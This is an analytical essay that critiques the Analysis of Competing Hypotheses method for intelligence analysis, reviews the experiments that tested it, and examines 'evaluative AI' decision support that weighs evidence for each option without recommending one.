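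The philosopher Karl Popper popularised the logical argument that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", while no number of white swans can prove it. David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist who has run several trials of ACH, objects that this applies to universal claims, while intelligence analysts mostly deal with particular events. "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon" is a claim about one country at one time, and it is hard to think of one report that would refute it outright, because the report could be mistaken or Iran could have planted it.

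I think Mandel is right about most cases, and the matrix shows why this matters. If staff could not have had the deleted draft, its probability under a staff leak would be zero. The whole product would then be zero, and Bayes' rule would reject a staff leak regardless of the other four items. At 5%, the draft counts strongly against a staff leak, but other evidence can outweigh it.

The conclusion can depend on how strong the objection is. If the probability of the draft under a staff leak were 1% instead of 5%, Bayes' rule would favour hacking by nearly 2 to 1, in agreement with ACH. The favoured hypothesis changes at about 1.9%. An analyst could reasonably call both 1% and 5% "highly inconsistent" and rate both −2, even though they lead to different conclusions. Counting minuses works best when contrary evidence nearly refutes a hypothesis, and it becomes less reliable as that evidence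 gets weaker.

### Base rates, consistency and repeated evidence

The inconsistency score also doesn't account for base rates, meaning how common each kind of explanation is before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose that 60% of past leaks from similar offices came from staff, 20% from hackers and 20% from misdirected emails. Bayes' rule would then put the probability of a staff leak at 88%. If the shares for staff and hackers were swapped, it would be 47%, and hacking would be slightly more likely. The ACH scores would be −2, −1 and −5 in both cases. An analyst could add the base rate to the matrix as an item of evidence, since Heuer defines evidence broadly, but its rating would be on the same coarse scale and would count only if negative.

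The method also doesn't define "consistent". Karvetski and Mandel (2020) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that one analyst may take it to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and a third just a feeling that the two match. The two probabilities can be very different. Pope and Jøsang discuss an example from two researchers at MITRE, an American research organisation, in which someone detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. An analyst who associates krypton with uranium enrichment may conclude that the country probably has a nuclear programme. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so an oil-producing country may well have it anyway.

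Suppose the chance of finding krypton is 90% if there is an enrichment programme and 60% if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so an analyst who had put the probability of a programme at 10% should raise it only to about 14%. ACH can help because an analyst who goes through the matrix properly has to ask how well krypton fits the hypothesis that there is no programme. But she still has to think of the pipelines, and to judge how likely krypton is without a programme rather than how likely a programme is given krypton.

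Heuer suggested an optional refinement in which analysts estimate, for each cell, the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule uses these probabilities, but Heuer still ranked hypotheses by their minuses.

Another problem is that analysts must decide what counts as one item of evidence. Suppose a security firm finds no malware on the office's computers, and the analyst rates this −1 for hacking and +2 for the other explanations. Hacking and a staff leak are now tied at −2. If she lists the desktop and laptop computers separately, hacking falls to −3 and a staff leak ranks first, although she has learned nothing new. A person or AI system writing the rows can therefore change the ranking by splitting or combining evidence.

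Bayes' rule doesn't automatically prevent double-counting. Suppose the analyst lists the early draft as evidence, then adds a separate item for its spelling mistakes, which the office later corrected. If she multiplies by the draft's probabilities twice, the odds shift from 2.7 to 1 in favor of a staff leak to 1.5 to 1 in favor of hacking. To apply the rule correctly, she should ask how probable the mistakes are given both the hypothesis and the fact that the copy is an early draft. The answer is close to 100% under every hypothesis, so the mistakes add nothing. ACH doesn't include an instruction to make this check. Karvetski and Mandel report an earlier experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see.

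The scores also aren't probabilities, so an analyst can't tell from −1 and −2 how much more likely one explanation is than another. If she states probabilities separately, the matrix doesn't ensure that they add up to 100%. The unpacking effect makes a wrong total a real risk when there are three or more hypotheses.

### What the method does well

Some of these criticisms apply less to Heuer than to people who read the totals mechanically. He called the count of minuses "only a rough ranking", since some evidence matters more than the rest and a single symbol can't show how inconsistent each item is with a hypothesis. He also wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." In the example, the analyst would go to the deleted draft at his sixth step. She might find that several employees had kept printed copies, which would remove the main objection to a staff leak.

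His advice for an analyst who disagrees with the matrix is less reassuring. He assumes that she has left out something that influenced her and tells her to add it, so that the matrix reflects her best judgment. He may well be right, but an analyst who keeps adding factors until the matrix supports her conclusion loses the chance to learn that she was wrong. In Intel Today's version of the eight steps, analysts compare their own conclusions with the inconsistency scores. This at least reveals any mismatch, but analysts still need a reason to trust either their conclusions or the scores.

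The finished matrix also records what the analysts considered and which assumptions they made, so a reviewer can check them later. If two analysts disagree about the leak, they can look for the cells they rated differently and may discover that only one of them knew about the printed copies. These benefits don't depend on the scoring rule, and they would help someone check an AI system's conclusion, provided the matrix shows what actually led the system to that conclusion.

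Its attention to diagnostic evidence is probably the best part of ACH. Heuer observes that analysts who rate every item of evidence against every hypothesis often find that their judgment rests on very few facts. He also reports that they commonly become less confident in their first answer and give the alternatives more weight. Whether that makes them more accurate depends on how good the first answer was.

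Heuer applies the same thinking to India's 1998 nuclear tests, which surprised American intelligence agencies. They had seen no sign that India would test soon. He argues that analysts using ACH would certainly have considered the hypothesis that India was secretly preparing a test. They would then have had to ask whether they could expect to see any sign of the preparations. If India was likely to succeed in hiding them, analysts were almost as likely to see nothing if a test was coming as if it wasn't, so seeing nothing should hardly have reassured them. The reasoning is sound, but Heuer chose the example knowing what had happened. Analysts at the time might have listed the hypothesis and still thought it unlikely.

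### Repairing the scores

The simplest fixes to the scoring give some items of evidence more weight than others. Analysts often use ACH through software from the Palo Alto Research Center, where they rate each item's credibility and relevance as well as its consistency with each hypothesis. Credibility matters because evidence can be false, as when part of the case for invading Iraq relied on claims fabricated by an informant code-named Curveball. But the software still produces an inconsistency score, which leaves out supporting evidence however the items are weighted.

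A more thorough fix is to replace the ratings with probabilities and use all of them. Analysts who prefer adding to multiplying can add the logarithms. With base-10 logarithms, the totals for the leak are about −1.7 for a staff leak, −2.1 for hacking and −3.5 for a misdirected email, and the total closest to zero is the best. This looks much like an ACH score, except that each neutral rating now lowers the total, by 0.4 if its probability is 40%. Analysts can also add the logarithm of each base rate.

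Pope and Jøsang went further in a version called ACH-SL. It keeps Heuer's steps for listing hypotheses and evidence, reporting conclusions and naming signs to watch for, but changes the analysis in between. Analysts supply base rates. For evidence that would result from a hypothesis, they estimate how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. For evidence that would help cause the hypothesised event, they estimate how likely the hypothesis is with and without that evidence. Software then calculates how diagnostic each item is, so analysts don't have to judge this themselves. It uses subjective logic, a probability calculus that also represents how unsure people are about their estimates. Other researchers have added Bayesian networks, which can represent items of evidence that depend on one another.

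These repairs fix the arithmetic but require the analyst to supply more numbers. Even the small matrix above needs 15 probabilities as well as the base rates, and ACH-SL needs more. Someone may have measured such figures for a medical test, but for a leaked report they are mostly guesses. As the example shows, changing one guess from 5% to 1% can change the answer. Writing the guesses down at least lets other people challenge them.

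## What happened when the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses was tested?

*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), which Mandel co-wrote, found only six experiments on ACH, described in seven articles. It concluded that the method has little or no overall benefit and may do harm.

Mandel also co-wrote four of the seven articles, and those four cover three of the six experiments, so the review isn't independent of the work it assesses. A reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2024) list the sample sizes, which add up to 685 people. Only 69 had worked as intelligence analysts, and 50 of those took part in a single experiment.

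### Four tribes and a captive

That experiment took place at a British intelligence organisation, with analysts who were about to take its regular course on ACH. The researchers randomly chose 25 to take the course first and then use ACH on a test problem. The other 25 did the problem before the course, using any method they liked. A 2018 paper reports the probabilities the analysts gave, and *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes how they worked. The two papers count as one piece of evidence, because the same people did the same problem once.

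In the problem, a government had captured a randomly chosen man from an invented region and wanted to know which of four tribes he belonged to. The Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. Analysts learned 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, along with the percentage of each tribe that shared each characteristic. For example, he was under 40, like 10% of the Acanda. He had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could assume he wasn't lying.

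The analysts therefore had every number they needed to apply Bayes' rule. If the 12 facts are independent within each tribe, the rule gives probabilities of 8% for the Acanda, 15% for the Bango, 46% for the Conda and 31% for the Dengo.

An analyst needs both the facts and the base rates to get this right. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows how strongly the 12 facts favour it. The result is about 1.6 for the Acanda, 1.5 for the Conda and 0.7 for each of the others. The Acanda and the Conda are nearly tied on the facts alone, and the Conda end up well ahead of the Acanda only because there are six times as many of them. An analyst who used only the base rates would choose the Dengo.

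| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the Conda as the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Correlation between the rated and actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The error is the average gap between an analyst's probabilities and those given by Bayes' rule. It was slightly larger with ACH, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 0.02 decrease in error to a 0.11 increase, so ACH is unlikely to have helped much on this measure.

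The results for the analysts' choices are much less precise. About a third of each group chose the right tribe, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. With so few people, a rough 95% interval for the effect of ACH runs from 24 percentage points worse to 29 points better. This imprecision matters for oversight because an overseer's task is closer to choosing the most likely answer than to stating four probabilities.

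Both groups gave the four tribes far too much probability in total, as the unpacking effect would predict. When the question was only whether the man came from a hostile or a friendly tribe, the two answers added up to nearly 100% (95% with ACH and 98% without it). The inflated totals for the four tribes explain nearly all of the difference in error between the groups. Once the researchers adjusted each analyst's four answers to add up to 100%, the gap shrank to 0.01. So the analysts who used ACH were hardly any worse at telling the tribes apart, but they were more prone to rate all of them as too likely. Neither group ranked the tribes well, with an average correlation with the correct order of 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it.

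The one clear benefit of ACH was that analysts rated the usefulness of each of the 12 facts far more accurately. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the ratings with how much each fact would improve someone's chance of picking the right tribe. The improvement fits Heuer's reason for working across the matrix one row at a time.

But the analysts don't seem to have turned this into better answers. Without ACH, those who rated the facts more accurately tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42), but with ACH there was almost no relationship (−0.10). The researchers suggest that ACH directs attention to each item of evidence but then offers a poor way of combining the items. That is plausible given the scoring rule, but they hadn't predicted the result, and with about 25 people per group, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

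### What the analysts did with the method

Dhami and colleagues also examined the analysts' written work. All 25 who had learned ACH drew a matrix and rated the evidence in it, but just five followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Nineteen counted evidence on both sides, and one counted only evidence in favour. Since the rule discards useful information, ignoring the rule may well have helped them.

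Sixteen of the 25 untrained analysts drew a matrix without being told to, and 14 of those put the hypotheses across the top, as Heuer recommends. The experiment therefore compared ACH with the analysts' own methods, which were often structured too.

The ACH group was more thorough in some respects. Twenty-three of them included all 12 facts, compared with 17 of the others, and 15 checked whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed, which only one of the others did. The ACH group was less careful about base rates, probably because ACH has no step for them. It also produced more ties. Twenty of the 25 ranked at least two tribes as equally likely, compared with three of the 16 untrained analysts who ranked all four. A five-point scale makes ties likely because quite different percentages get the same rating.

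The trained analysts were also inconsistent. Only one of the 25 applied the rating scale in the same way throughout, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose scoring the researchers could check. More worryingly, nine of the 25 reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, while all 16 untrained analysts whose work allowed the comparison reached one that matched their earlier reasoning.

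In more than a third of these cases, a reviewer who checked the matrix would not have been checking the reasons for the conclusion. This weakens the case for ACH as a record that others can check, a benefit Gustafson claims for structured assessments in general in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

The researchers also tried to improve the analysts' probabilities with statistical adjustments. One correction changes the four probabilities as little as possible until they add up to 100%. If an analyst says 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so each figure drops by 5 points. Across all 50 analysts, this correction cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging their corrected answers then brought it down to 0.09, 61% below the original. Groups of only three analysts were enough to get most of the gain from averaging.

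These effects are much larger than any ACH achieved, but they are less impressive than they look. An analyst who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of about 0.14, lower than the typical analyst's even after the first correction. One who copied the population shares would have had an error of about 0.10, almost as low as that of the corrected average of 50 people.

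The researchers noticed part of this problem themselves. When they averaged random answers, the error fell by a similar amount, because averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, and averaging random answers didn't, so at least some of the gain came from combining what different analysts had understood.

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) tested the same kinds of correction with 147 Canadians, who acted as analysts and judged three hypotheses. The corrections again improved accuracy greatly, while ACH did not improve it and made the probabilities less coherent, meaning that they broke the rules of probability more often. Participants gave their probabilities before and after using ACH. When the researchers averaged across people, the earlier answers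 were more accurate, and the difference grew as they averaged more people.

The experiment also included a method based on Bayes' rule, which didn't improve accuracy either. This is discouraging for attempts to repair ACH by replacing its ratings with probabilities, since better arithmetic may not be enough when people still have to supply the inputs.

More elaborate ways of averaging don't always help. In the experiment on the tribes, giving more weight to analysts whose probabilities were more coherent did slightly worse than a plain average. Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) later found some support for this weighting, but also found that it sometimes makes the average less accurate.

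### Vaguer evidence and a form that enforced the steps

Real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel used vaguer evidence. In their online experiment, 227 Canadian graduates judged six graffiti cases. In each case the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist, and the evidence was a background check and two informants' claims. In one case, the check found he was "likely" to be a street artist. An informant whose reliability nobody could judge agreed, while a "completely reliable" informant said he was in a gang.

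Before seeing any cases, participants stated the probability they attached to each of these labels, so the researchers could work out what each person should conclude from the evidence as that person understood it. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75% and thinks the first informant is right 55% of the time and the second 95%. The odds that the suspect is a street artist start at 3 to 1. The first informant raises them to about 3.7 to 1, and the second divides them by 19, leaving about 1 to 5. That person should put the probability that the suspect is a gang member at about 84%.

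An online form led people using ACH through the ratings for each case, showed the score for each rating and asked them to add up the totals, so they had little chance to skip steps. They still did no better than people working without a method. Overall, participants' probabilities favoured the same hypothesis as their own Bayesian calculation only 65% of the time, and both groups gave probabilities too close to 50%.

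ACH may have made judgments slightly less reliable. The six cases formed three pairs, and the same evidence pointed in opposite directions in the two cases of each pair, so a consistent person would swap the two probabilities. Answers departed from this pattern by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Both groups gave the two hypotheses a combined probability between 113% and 121%, depending on the cases. This is another exception to the rule that people handle two hypotheses well, and a larger one than in the experiment with the tribes.

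The matrices also showed that people gave weight to uninformative claims. If someone believes that an informant is right only half the time, the informant's claim shouldn't favour either hypothesis. But in the ACH ratings, such a claim had about 30% of the effect of one from a perfectly reliable informant. Karvetski and Mandel point out that three worthless informants could then roughly cancel out one excellent informant on the other side. They didn't collect these ratings from people working without ACH, who may have made the same mistake. An overseer could also make it by giving some weight to an argument that she knows the AI system could have written for either answer.

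The suspects in this experiment were imaginary and the cases had no correct answers, so the researchers could only check whether people's judgments were coherent. Coherence and accuracy often go together, but coherent judgments can still be wrong, so the experiment can't show whether ACH made anyone more or less accurate.

### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

Heuer was trying to counter confirmation bias, so it may be fairer to test whether ACH does that. The trial that looks most favourable to ACH is *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004; republished 2008). The researchers asked 24 employees of a research company to judge what caused the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The possible explanations were a crewman ramming powder into the gun too hard, a spark from static electricity, and sabotage by the gun captain. Participants read 60 items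 of evidence in four batches of 15, arranged so that ramming and sabotage looked best early on but static electricity had the least evidence against it by the end.

After each batch, participants said how confident they were in each explanation. Those who were more confident in an explanation tended to rate the next batch as more favourable to it. The correlation was 0.36 without ACH and 0.28 with it, but the difference was not significant.

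The favourable result appears only when participants are divided by experience. Among those who had never worked as analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among those with analyst experience, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that wasn't significant. So ACH seemed to help beginners, while experienced analysts showed little bias even without it.

This is an interesting hint, but it comes from comparing seven people with five. The significance test also treats nine pairs of ratings from each person as if they came from nine different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. In addition, people using ACH rated each item of evidence as they read it, while the others filled in their ratings at the end. The researchers found no sign that the delay mattered, but could check only among the 12 experienced participants.

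ACH also affected how people misread evidence. When participants without ACH saw a connection between an explanation and evidence the researchers considered irrelevant to it, they usually took the evidence as support (61 of 78 times). Participants using ACH took such evidence as support about half the time (53 of 101) and as opposition the rest. Their mistakes were more balanced but no less frequent. ACH also didn't make people more willing to give up the explanation they had first favoured. It is hard to say whether they should have, because nobody has established what caused the explosion.

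Martha Whitesmith ran a more realistic experiment in 2016 (*The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias*, 2020). She disguised the intelligence on Iraq's supposed biological and nuclear weapons and gave it to seven people from British intelligence and 39 staff and students at King's College London. Some used the version of ACH that the British government was teaching its analysts. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias, or on the tendency to give extra weight to the information that comes first or last. But Whitesmith calculated that, with so few people, she had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 23% chance of detecting a small one.

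Maegherman and colleagues (2020) tested ACH on a legal case with 191 people from Dutch and Belgian law faculties, far more than in either of the other trials on bias. According to the 2024 review, no study, including this one, has shown that ACH has an overall positive effect.

Several other early studies didn't compare ACH with ordinary reasoning, so they can't show whether it works. Dhami and colleagues describe one by Convertino and colleagues (2008), in which nine groups of three students all used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias appeared in every group and was stronger when the members started with similar beliefs. This suggests that it helps to have people who disagree, but it doesn't show how the groups would have done without ACH. In another study, by Kretz and colleagues (2012), 27 junior engineers used either ACH or one of two other techniques, neither of which was mainly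 for testing hypotheses. ACH didn't consistently do better, and some people in the comparison groups already knew ACH.

Pirolli, Good and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of a Computer Support Tool for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, had 25 students at the Naval Postgraduate School in California use ACH on two cases, about half of them with software from the Palo Alto Research Center and the rest on paper. The two groups considered similar numbers of hypotheses and similar amounts of evidence. The software group found the work less demanding, rating it 3.9 out of 7 compared with 5.1 for the paper group. Because both groups used ACH, the comparison doesn't show whether the method is worth using.

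### The case in favour

People who try ACH tend to like it. On average, the students rated the chance that it would improve their reports at 4 or more out of 5. In a related study, six naval reservists solved one problem in their usual way and then another with the software. They considered more hypotheses with the software and wanted to use ACH in future work. However, they always used it second, so they may have got better with practice. Their enthusiasm also isn't strong evidence that ACH works, since people can easily mistake being thorough for being right.

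Some results on performance are more favourable. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), a 2000 paper by Robert Folker of the US Air Force found that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. Cheikes and colleagues describe the same research as mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another. The research is still useful here because it is one of the few studies that tested whether analysts got the answer right.

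In 2017, Stephen Coulthart reviewed 12 structured techniques and judged ACH effective and the evidence for it highly credible. The three experiments by Mandel and his colleagues came later, but Coulthart's judgment was generous even at the time, because the earlier trials were small and few of them measured accuracy.

Other researchers have had better results with looser methods. Stromer-Galley and colleagues developed a flexible technique that has no matrix and counts supporting evidence when ranking hypotheses. Their favourable results therefore support helping people compare hypotheses in some form, but not ACH itself. If anything, the results suggest that the parts of ACH Heuer's critics object to aren't necessary.

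### Were the tests fair?

Defenders of ACH can object that analysts never get a problem as tidy as the one about the tribes, which listed every hypothesis, ruled out lying and had only 12 items of evidence. Dhami and colleagues reply that ACH should do better on an easy problem than on a hard one, so if it fails here it will probably fail at work too. This doesn't follow, because much of what ACH offers is useful only when a problem is messy. Its reminders about missing hypotheses and deception, and its help in keeping track of a lot of material, could add little here.

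The experiments on the USS Iowa and on Iraq's weapons were more realistic in this respect, and they found no benefit for experienced analysts. But they were also the smallest, which made them the least able to detect an effect, and they measured bias instead of accuracy. The larger experiments used simpler problems.

The 50 British analysts all worked on the same problem, and its very unequal base rates put ACH at a disadvantage. ACH might have done better if the hypotheses had started out equally likely. But in real intelligence work they often don't, so a method for general use should be able to handle unequal base rates.

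A weaker objection is that the analysts were inexperienced, with an average of 14 months in the job, and that experts might have benefited more from the method. The limited evidence suggests the opposite, since only the beginners seemed to benefit in the USS Iowa experiment. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that following ACH's many steps may distract analysts from the subject itself. This would harm good analysts the most and might even help the weakest. Nobody seems to have tested this idea directly.

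The notes on Hypothesis suggest that Heuer's ideas may now be so widespread that analysts in the comparison groups had already absorbed them. The matrices that untrained analysts drew without prompting fit this explanation. If this is right, the experiment shows how much a course in ACH adds for people who already think partly in Heuer's way, and it understates what his ideas have done for the profession. But the explanation fits the two Canadian experiments less well, because their participants were members of the public and ACH didn't help them either.

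Another complaint is that the course lasted only half a day, but it was the organisation's own course, taught by its own trainers, so the experiment tested what analysts actually receive. Short training can also work. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts a brief lesson in how to lay out and combine information. The share who consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable rose from 53% before the lesson to 83% after it. The second test came straight after the lesson and used similar problems, so the improvement may not last or carry over to other work. Still, the result suggests that the content of the ACH course may matter as much as its length.

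The most serious objection is that hardly anyone followed the method. If only five of the 25 analysts used ACH's scoring rule, the experiment is much better evidence of what happens when an agency teaches ACH and orders people to use it than of what happens when they use it properly. The effect of teaching it is probably more important to an agency deciding whether to run the course. The problem also occurs outside this experiment. Dhami and colleagues cite a study of army intelligence officers who resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. They also note that a British defence manual departs from Heuer's rule by having analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up all the scores.

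The graffiti experiment comes closest to answering this objection, because its online form forced people to use the scoring rule. Following the steps more faithfully didn't produce a benefit there. But the form covered only part of the method. It supplied the hypotheses and the evidence, and didn't require people to look for assumptions that might overturn their conclusion.

The three experiments by Mandel and his colleagues included 424 people and used different kinds of evidence, and none found that ACH improved probability judgments. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, at least on short problems where someone has already listed the hypotheses. The experiments also undermine the view, common among people who teach these techniques, that analysts have nothing to lose by using them, because people who used ACH made less coherent judgments and neglected base rates. The experiments didn't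 establish that ACH makes judgments less accurate, since the larger error in the experiment on the tribes could have been chance.

The trials leave open several possible benefits of ACH. It might help a team find out why its members disagree, or help an analyst think of an explanation she would otherwise have missed. It might also be useful in an investigation that lasts for months and involves hundreds of reports. Even on short problems, it might modestly improve people's chances of choosing the right hypothesis, because the experiments were too small to detect such an improvement or didn't measure it.

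The trials are also only indirect evidence about overseeing AI systems. Participants built the matrix themselves from evidence that came without a recommendation. None of the trials gave people advice that was usually right and then measured whether comparing the hypotheses helped them notice when it was wrong.

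## Do people decide better when an AI system weighs each option and recommends none?

Analysts who used ACH had to fill in the matrix themselves, and many did so inconsistently. An AI system could instead calculate how strongly each piece of evidence favours each hypothesis and leave the conclusion to a person. The computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) proposed this kind of decision support in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* and called it evaluative AI. At least three experiments have since compared it with systems that recommend an answer. People judged more accurately with evaluative AI in one experiment but not in another, and in the third the result depended on the question.

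### Miller's argument

Early decision-support systems gave recommendations that people often ignored out of distrust or followed blindly, even when the recommendations were wrong. Designers had assumed that people would think about each one before following it. They then added explanations, but people often don't engage with these enough to decide better. Miller says this is because recommendations take control away from the person making the decision and don't fit the way people reason.

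The second reason draws on research by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, summarises their finding that people quickly narrow a decision down to a few options, then look for the pros and cons of each. A system built on Miller's proposal might tell a doctor that diseases A and C are the most likely, without choosing between them. It would then show her the evidence for and against whichever one she wanted to examine. Miller intends the proposal for decisions that are fairly important and don't come up often.

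Neither premise shows that people will decide more accurately. Someone can have more control and use it badly. A tool that fits people's natural reasoning could make it easier to settle on one answer and then look for evidence to support it, the habit that Heuer designed ACH to change. Miller's version includes the evidence against an option, but the person has to look at it and take it seriously.

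Evaluative AI also differs from asking a language model to argue for each answer. In the experiments below, software calculates the evidence for every option by the same rule, so good writing can't make a bad option look better, though a mistake in the underlying model still can.

### How to weigh a piece of evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put the proposal into practice with a measure called weight of evidence. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a hypothesis against its negation:

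weight of evidence = log [ P(feature if the hypothesis is true) / P(feature if it is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means that the feature is equally common either way. Because the weights are logarithms, they simply add to the logarithm of the prior odds:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the weights

Suppose a model sorts houses into low, medium and high price bands, each equally common, and has to place a house that is old but well built. In these invented figures, 60% of low-priced houses are old, compared with 30% of medium-priced and 10% of high-priced ones. Because the medium and high bands are equally common, 20% of the houses outside the low band are old. The likelihood ratio for "low" is 0.60 / 0.20, or 3, and the weight is its base-10 logarithm, 0.48. The other weights come from the same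 calculation.

| Feature (share of low, medium and high-priced houses that have it) | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (60%, 30%, 10%) | +0.48 | −0.07 | −0.65 |
| Well built (10%, 40%, 60%) | −0.70 | +0.06 | +0.38 |
| **Sum of the two weights** | **−0.22** | **−0.01** | **−0.27** |
| **Weight of both features taken together** | **−0.18** | **+0.30** | **−0.18** |
| **Probability by Bayes' rule** | **25%** | **50%** | **25%** |

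The sum correctly ranks "medium" first, but it makes the two features look irrelevant to that band, when they raise its probability from 33% to 50%. Weights add up exactly only if the features are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Here the features are independent within each band, but "not medium" mixes cheap houses, which are often old and seldom well built, with expensive houses, which are seldom old and often well built. Only 6% of the houses in that mixture are both old and well built, about half as many as independence would imply. This problem doesn't arise with two hypotheses, but with three or more, someone who looks at the weights for one option may miss support that comes from a combination of features.

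Even so, this is a clear improvement on ACH's inconsistency score. It counts evidence for and against a hypothesis, measures that evidence relative to the alternatives, and takes its probabilities from data instead of an analyst's guesses.

Le and colleagues also want people to adjust each feature's weight according to how important they think the feature is. A doctor looking at an image of a skin lesion, for example, should ignore the patient's hair even if the model has given it a large weight. That makes sense when the doctor knows the model has picked up a meaningless pattern. For houses, they told people that construction quality, age and location mattered more than the kitchen, fireplaces and air conditioning, because the first three are hard to change. This advice is harder to justify, because the weights already reflect how closely each feature is related to price.

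### House prices, with a model that was wrong half the time

Le and colleagues tested the method on 302 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person judged 12 houses in Ames, Iowa. For each house, they saw six features and estimated how likely it was to be in each price band. The researchers had picked the houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about six.

One group saw the model's recommendation and the weights for and against it. A second group saw those weights but not the recommendation, so they didn't know which price band the weights referred to. The third group got the evaluative version, which showed no recommendation but let them look up the weights for every band.

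| Result | Recommendation with its weights | Weights without a label | Weights for every band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the model was right (a) | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Right when the model was wrong (b) | 26% | 46% | 47% |
| Right overall | 54% | 52% | 61% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time taken | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The percentages follow from the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance that Le and colleagues report. (They describe over-reliance as making the same wrong choice as the model, but their formula counts any wrong choice about a house that the model got wrong. The table uses the formula.)

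Compared with seeing a recommendation, seeing weights for every band raised people's accuracy by about 21 points when the model was wrong and lowered it by about 7 points when the model was right. People over-relied on the model much less and under-relied on it slightly more, and both changes were statistically significant. All three groups took about the same time.

The Brier score also improved significantly, but it was still worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by always giving their chosen band a 50% probability.

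When the model was wrong, people who saw unlabelled weights did almost exactly as well as those who saw weights for every band, so hiding the recommendation may have been enough to reduce over-reliance. Weights for every band helped when the model was right, raising accuracy from 59% to 76%. People who couldn't tell what the weights referred to mostly relied on their own ideas about houses.

Le and colleagues didn't test a recommendation together with the weights for every band, so it isn't clear that the recommendation has to be hidden. They also had no unaided group, so all three displays could have made people worse at judging the houses that the model got wrong, with the evaluative version harming their judgment least.

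The overall gain also depends on how often the model is wrong. The gain in accuracy when the model was wrong was 3.1 times the loss when it was right, so the display would stop improving overall accuracy once the model was right about 76% of the time. At 75%, people would be right about 68% of the time with either display. These estimates assume that people would treat a better model the same way, but they might well trust it more.

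### Incomes, with a model that was right three times in four

Kornowicz filled some of these gaps in an experiment with 375 people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts about someone, such as their age and whether they had a degree, and estimated the probability that this person earned more than the median income. Participants did this for four people and received £3 plus a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Kornowicz paid well for a few answers to imitate the important, infrequent decisions Miller had in mind.

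Kornowicz used a simple statistical model that classified 15 of the 20 people in the experiment correctly. A standard technique divided each prediction into contributions from the 20 facts, and the display listed the facts that pointed to a high income beside those that pointed to a low one. In a pretest, people had struggled with bar charts like those in the house-price experiment, so he added a written description. In the evaluative AI group, people had to click a button to see each side.

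| Group | People | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant. Evaluative AI had the worst average score, and a rough 95% interval for its effect compared with no help runs from 0.01 better to 0.07 worse, so evaluative AI is unlikely to have helped much here and may have done harm.

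Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened the evidence for all four decisions. The evidence-only group saw the same material without having to ask for it and had a better average score. The difference could be chance, but we would also expect it if having to click a button leads some people to skip the evidence.

People in the evaluative AI group also seem to have thought less about the facts. When Kornowicz asked everyone how they had decided, 55% of that group mentioned at least one fact about the person they were judging, such as a degree, compared with 92% of those without help. He suggests that people with AI support may have left some of the thinking to it. If so, hiding the recommendation didn't give them back as much control as Miller hoped.

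According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025), evaluative AI takes more mental effort, and people may prefer a simple recommendation. Kornowicz also expected it to take more effort, but people in all five groups reported similar effort. Those who could see evidence took 10 to 16 seconds longer per decision.

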